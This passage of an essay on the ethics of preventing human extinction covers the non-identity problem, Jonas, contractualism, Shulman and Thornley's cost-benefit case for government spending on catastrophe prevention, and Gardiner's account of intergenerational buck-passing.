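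Suppose a government saves money by neglecting prevention, and 200 years later a catastrophe kills everyone. With a different policy, those victims would never have existed. If their lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the policy was not worse for any of them, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem.

Parfit doesn't conclude that such policies are harmless. He discusses a 14-year-old girl who has a child now and gives it a bad start in life. If she waited, she would have a different child, with a better start. Most people think it would be better to wait, although having the child now is not worse for that child. Parfit suggests that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This principle covers the girl's choice but not extinction, which greatly reduces the number of people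 who ever live. Parfit hoped to find a wider principle, which he called Theory X, but did not find one in *Reasons and Persons*.

The problem seems less serious for killing than for leaving people poorer. Suppose a bomber's van blocks a street, and two strangers stuck behind it start talking and later marry. Years afterwards, his bomb kills their daughter. She would not have existed without the bomb, and her life was worth living, but it would be absurd for the bomber to say he had not wronged her. People who die because someone packed nuclear waste badly also seem to have been wronged. It is less clear that those who merely failed to prevent a natural disaster wronged its victims, because they did not attack anyone.

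The non-identity problem also has little force over short periods. If a catastrophe comes in ten years, nearly all its victims over ten will have been alive when people decided whether to prevent it.

### Why it would be wrong to let humanity die out

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason for prevention that doesn't depend on harm to particular people. He argued that older ethics dealt mainly with people nearby and immediate effects, while modern technology can affect all later generations. He therefore proposed that people should act only in ways compatible with the survival of genuine human life on Earth. In his view, people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity. When that is at stake and forecasts disagree, he thought people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

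Jonas thought that this duty was not owed to future individuals, since people who do not exist have no right to be born. That avoids the non-identity problem, but it meant he had to find another basis for the duty. He argued that nature has purposes and that existence is better than non-existence. He also pointed to a newborn baby, whose helplessness seems to oblige anyone who sees it to care for it. People do feel that obligation, but the baby already exists, so it is doubtful that the example supports a duty to ensure that there are still people in a thousand years.

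Jonas's rule about forecasts has the weakness that Sunstein found in strong versions of the precautionary principle. A new technology might wipe out humanity or protect it from something else that would, so there can be a bad forecast both for developing it and for forgoing it. The word "genuine" is also vague, and a government could use it to suppress ways of life it disliked. Jonas considered whether an authoritarian government might be better at imposing the necessary sacrifices.

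A more common argument is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. This explains why a disaster that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed nearly everyone. But the argument relies on the claim that it is good to create happy people. Parfit thought reasonable people could accept or reject one version of this claim, that existence benefits the people created. As Thorstad argues, the argument's strength also depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive.

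Public opinion gives the argument only limited support. When Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people whether extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that a few people survive, only 23 per cent said it was. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the figure rose to 50 per cent when people were prompted to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Gottlieb calls the usual answer misguided. But a change of wording more than tripled the figure, so many people may not have a settled view.

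Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a very different conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. People who will never exist cannot reject anything, so they have no complaint about not being born. She also doesn't think it is wrong merely to end civilisation or intelligent life. In her view, extinction would be wrong because existing people would die early or in pain, or would suffer from knowing that nobody would come after them. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody minded, it would not be wrong for humanity to die out.

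Many people find that last result hard to accept. But it makes little difference for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, since these would all kill people who wanted to live. Contractualism can also give weight to people not yet born who will be alive when a catastrophe strikes, provided it can deal with the non-identity problem.

Contractualism has more trouble with small risks and large numbers. Contractualists usually compare individuals' complaints instead of adding them up. If a measure would reduce each person's risk of death by one in a million but cause one worker's death, the worker's complaint looks much stronger than anyone else's, even though the measure would save 8,000 of eight billion people. And if a refuge would save only a few hundred people in a disaster that killed everyone else, contractualism gives their lives the usual weight but adds nothing for the generations that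 might descend from them.

### How much prevention is worth to people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more prevention than governments pay for. They think governments should not rely on the value of future lives when deciding how much to spend, because doing so could require people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it.

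"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. It uses Ord's estimates for the next century of a 10 per cent risk from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war, for a combined risk of about 17 per cent. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

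They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment and vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new germs, safer handling of nuclear weapons, and research on AI safety. Their itemised costs add up to about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. The benefits follow in steps:

1. The measures reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
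2. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7 per cent, it is worth $646 billion today.
6. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share is about $517 billion.

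The lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of a statistical life is $7 million. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The proposed measures would cost each American about $1,200, for an expected benefit worth nearly $2,000.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious figures. They think the measures would actually cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

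The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk. The paper supports the figure of 0.1 points with a thought experiment in which readers imagine many worlds like this one and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. A reduction of that size is about a twentieth of the estimated risk. If the risk were a tenth as large and the measures removed the same share of it, the benefit to Americans now alive would fall to about $52 billion, far below the cost. With the more generous figures, the benefit would still exceed the cost.

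Another problem is that a package can be worth its price even if most of the money in it is wasted. Measures against pandemics account for about $300 billion of the itemised costs, while AI, the source of more than half of the estimated risk, gets at most $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley defend the pandemic spending separately. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than their pandemic measures would cost. This argument is more convincing than the main calculation because it is based on a disaster that has happened.

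The argument also has little bearing on distant threats. If the catastrophe were 80 years away instead of ten, the same reduction in risk would be worth less than $6 billion at a discount rate of 7 per cent, and most of the people it would save have not been born yet. This kind of cost-benefit analysis therefore supports early work on dangers that could strike within a few decades, but not a century of work on Mars.

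Refuges also do badly, since they would save few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to how much citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American would give $5 a year, the annual total would be $1.65 billion. They expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future lives enormous weight, because the most effective measures would already be funded. That seems likely for AI safety and pandemics, but Shulman and Thornley do not estimate the difference.

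Even if the calculation is right, it shows only that more prevention would be a good use of public money. To conclude that governments have a duty to fund it, we must also assume that they owe their citizens protection when it is worth more than it costs. That assumption is much easier to accept than Jonas's claims about nature, and it does not require settling the non-identity problem.

### Why each generation finds it reasonable to wait

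When the benefits of prevention come only after everyone who sacrificed for it has died, self-interest no longer supports it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the result intergenerational buck-passing in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011). Each generation can enjoy immediate benefits, such as cheap energy from fossil fuels, and leave most of the harm to later generations.

Suppose each generation can make its waste safe by giving up 10 units of welfare, which would spare the next generation a loss of 30. If every generation does this, each loses 10, whereas if none does, each one after the first loses 30. Nearly all of them would therefore prefer that everyone did it. But a generation cannot change what its ancestors did, and its own sacrifice helps only its successors. If it cares only about itself, it will not make the sacrifice, whatever the others do.

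When countries harm one another, they can make a treaty and punish those that break it, as they did over CFCs. Later generations can't bargain with earlier ones or punish them. The first generation has the least reason to start protecting later ones, because no earlier generation made sacrifices to protect it.

People who leave a hazard to later generations rarely admit to selfishness, and instead say that their grandchildren will be richer, know more and have better tools. These can be good reasons to wait, but the grandchildren will be able to give the same ones. If each generation accepts a 1 per cent risk of extinction while it waits, no single delay looks reckless, yet the chance that humanity dies out within 50 generations is about 40 per cent. Gardiner warns that people who benefit from delay are tempted to accept weak arguments for it, which he calls moral corruption.

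His account is too pessimistic for some dangers, because real generations overlap and parents care about their children. If Shulman and Thornley are right, people now alive would gain enough from preventing pandemics and nuclear war to pay for prevention themselves. Buck-passing is a greater obstacle to projects such as a Mars colony. Gottlieb cites it, along with discounting, as a reason democracies are unlikely to build one in time.

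Gardiner's argument permits some delays. A generation that has not yet buried its nuclear waste may be waiting for a safer method. If so, it should store the waste securely, pay for the research, set aside money for the burial, and say what would make it stop waiting. If it does none of this and expects its successors to solve the problem, it is passing the buck.
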